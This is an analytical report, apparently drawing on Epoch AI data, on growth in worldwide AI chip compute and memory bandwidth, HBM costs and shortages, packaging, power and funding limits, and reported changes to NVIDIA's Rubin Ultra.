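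A rate of 9.5× a year is only 90× every two years, so catching up doesn't explain the whole difference. The rest presumably comes from fitting a trend to a few years of data and a particular selection of models.

The 750× rate also fails as a forecast. GPT-3, published in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At 750× every two years, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-4, released that month, took about 2 × 10²⁵, some 160 times less. Gholami and colleagues put the growth in peak FLOP/s at 3× every two years, so the remaining 250× would have had to come mostly from more chips and longer runs.

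### Has the world's memory bandwidth outgrown its compute?

According to Epoch AI's headline figures, worldwide AI computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, and the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1× a year, reaching 70 million TB/s. This seems to contradict the trend on single chips, where compute has usually grown faster than bandwidth.

The two figures measure different things. The 70 million TB/s is the total memory bandwidth of all chips shipped since 2022. Epoch AI describes the 3.3× figure as growth in available capacity, but it fitted that trend to the compute sold in each quarter.

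A running total that starts from zero grows faster at first than the sales that feed it. If quarterly sales had grown at a steady 3.3× a year from the start of 2022, the total would have grown by about 3.8× a year between the end of 2022 and September 2025. Adding up the quarterly sales in Epoch AI's data gives an even higher rate:

| | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute sold per quarter | Since 2022 | 3.3× |
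| Compute sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Total compute sold | End of 2022 to September 2025 | 4.4× |
| Total bandwidth shipped | Since 2022 | 4.1× |

Total compute rose from 0.28 million to 16.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Compute therefore grew slightly faster than bandwidth when both are measured the same way.

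The two totals are otherwise comparable. Both cover the same five chip designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and neither subtracts retired chips. Epoch AI's sales data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024, which makes growth in both totals look somewhat faster. The bandwidth total has an extra source of error, because NVIDIA reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, and the H200 has 43% more bandwidth. Epoch AI estimated the split from six pieces of public evidence.

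Adding chips in the same mix raises total compute and total memory bandwidth by the same percentage, so one can outgrow the other only if the mix changes. The next table shows each chip's bandwidth divided by its compute in H100-equivalents.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Bandwidth | Bandwidth per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 2.04 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s |
| H100 | 1 | 3.35 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s |
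| H200 | 1 | 4.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 2.5 | 8.0 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 19.2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |

A100s made up 78% of the compute sold in 2022. As H100s replaced them, compute grew much faster than bandwidth. Bandwidth then grew faster than compute from mid-2024 to early 2025, when NVIDIA switched production from the H100 to the H200, which has more bandwidth but the same compute. All chips sold by late 2025 averaged between 3.5 and 4.2 TB/s per H100-equivalent, depending on which month the 70 million TB/s figure refers to.

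Rubin will again lower the average bandwidth per H100-equivalent, but only because H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin improves on the H100 by a larger factor in bandwidth than in compute, so by that measure its sales will raise total bandwidth faster than total compute.

### Is the growth of new capacity slowing?

New capacity is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold per quarter grew about 6× that year, when NVIDIA began selling the H100 in large numbers after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not yet booked any sales of Rubin in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

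A single developer's computing capacity can grow faster than the world total if the developer takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. A limit on worldwide production therefore doesn't immediately limit the largest training runs, although the companies have to outbid other buyers for the extra capacity.

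### What the memory in an AI chip costs

For chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI estimated how much the designers spend on each component.

| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies (the processor itself) | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other | 15% | 10% |

Allowing for uncertainty about memory's own cost, memory made up 48–56% of component spending in 2024 and 60–67% in 2025, so the ranges don't overlap. If the cost estimates for all the components are off in the least favorable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and do overlap. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

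Much of this is due to larger memories. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 GB, about twice the H200's 141 GB. More memory lets a chip work on more answers at once (see the section on reinforcement learning), so designers had a good reason to pay for it.

The 63% is a share of the cost of making the chip, which excludes racks, networks, power supply and buildings. HBM is a much smaller share of the chip's price. According to Epoch AI's sales data, buyers spent about $124 billion on chips from the four designers in the first three quarters of 2025, or about $165 billion at an annual rate. The designers spent roughly $32 billion on HBM for the year, about a fifth of that annual figure.

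If the price of HBM doubled and chip designers passed on the extra cost without adding a margin, chips would become about 20% more expensive and a fixed budget would buy 17% fewer of them. That loss is smaller than a year's growth. A shortage can do more harm than a high price, because a manufacturer can't finish a chip without its memory, whatever the buyer is willing to pay.

### Which component ran short

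According to Epoch AI, four AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and over 90% of its advanced packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic production. Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main limits on AI chip production. Designers who need more logic production can outbid the makers of phone and PC processors. But they already use almost all the HBM and advanced packaging, so AI chip production can grow only when suppliers add capacity.

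Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the three HBM suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold all they can make. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the machines. Epoch AI also reports that HBM prices rose sharply in early 2026. This is stronger evidence of a shortage than the chip designers' 90% share of HBM, because manufacturers make HBM almost entirely for AI chips, and these designers would use most of it even if there were plenty.

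In late 2024 and early 2025, the main limit on AI computing capacity was packaging, the step in which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, joins processor and memory on an interposer. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and the four designers' share of it fell to 80–85%. Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, when designers switched to chips with more of it. This happened even though the United States had restricted HBM sales to China, which had been a major buyer.

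Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. It also expects advanced logic production to become a more serious limit over the next few years, because Rubin and other new chips use the same 3-nanometre process as many other products. More memory alone would then not be enough to expand AI computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026) called HBM "perhaps the most binding constraint" on AI chip production as of late 2025. It quotes a Micron executive who considered the mismatch between supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the industry. Micron profits from high memory prices, but the reported offers to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines also suggest a severe shortage.

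No source estimates how many more chips manufacturers could have made with enough memory. The shortage affects companies differently. Shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their total compute grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer models are faster. A company that has secured its memory in advance can evidently still grow quickly.

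### Reported changes to Rubin Ultra

The shortage may also change chip design. NVIDIA's next large GPU is Rubin Ultra. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes both NVIDIA's announcements about the chip and an August 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site.

| | Announced by NVIDIA | Reported test versions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 TB | 192 GB or 256 GB |
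| Stacks | 16 | Fewer than 16 in some |
| Type | HBM4E | HBM4 in some |

The right-hand column is unconfirmed, and a company can test a version without selling it. NVIDIA said its roadmap was intact in response to an earlier report about a delay to the rack, so that statement is not evidence for or against the memory changes. The reported capacities are also strangely low, since the ordinary Rubin already has 288 GB. They may refer to only part of the Rubin Ultra package, which has four compute dies.

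*Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) describes a different change, also unconfirmed, in which NVIDIA is moving from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight.

A stack of eight dies holds a third less data than a stack of 12 but has the same number of data wires, so its peak bandwidth can stay the same. The same supply of memory dies would make 50% more stacks. Shorter stacks would hardly affect pretraining as long as the model still fits in memory, but they would leave reinforcement learning less room for key-value caches, so it would need smaller batches. Using fewer stacks would lower capacity and bandwidth, and replacing HBM4E with HBM4 would probably lower the bandwidth of each stack.

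If NVIDIA chose the shorter stacks, it would be giving up capacity to protect bandwidth and the number of chips it can build.

### Power and money

Power supply has so far kept up with chip production. In Epoch AI's sales data, the total rated power of chips sold per quarter grew about 2× a year, from 0.7 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2024 to 2.1 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025. Cooling and other equipment roughly double the power a data center needs, so the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 require about 4 gigawatts.

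Power currently seems to limit growth less than memory does. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, growing 2.3× a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chips also do about 30–40% more computation per watt each year. Together, these rates would allow compute at the largest site to grow about threefold a year, faster than the 2.5× for new chips worldwide. However, a record at one site doesn't show that power is available everywhere, and individual projects can still wait a long time for a grid connection.

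The role of money is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which is growth of about 1.5× a year. Computation per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years, or about 1.3× a year. Together, these rates would increase the compute these companies can buy by about 2× a year, somewhat less than the growth in compute sold. The companies must therefore be spending a larger share on AI chips, or other buyers must be making up the difference.

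Most leading AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, so demand is not the limit. But Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter of 2026, capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors. If that became difficult, funding could replace memory as the tightest limit before HBM suppliers catch up with demand.
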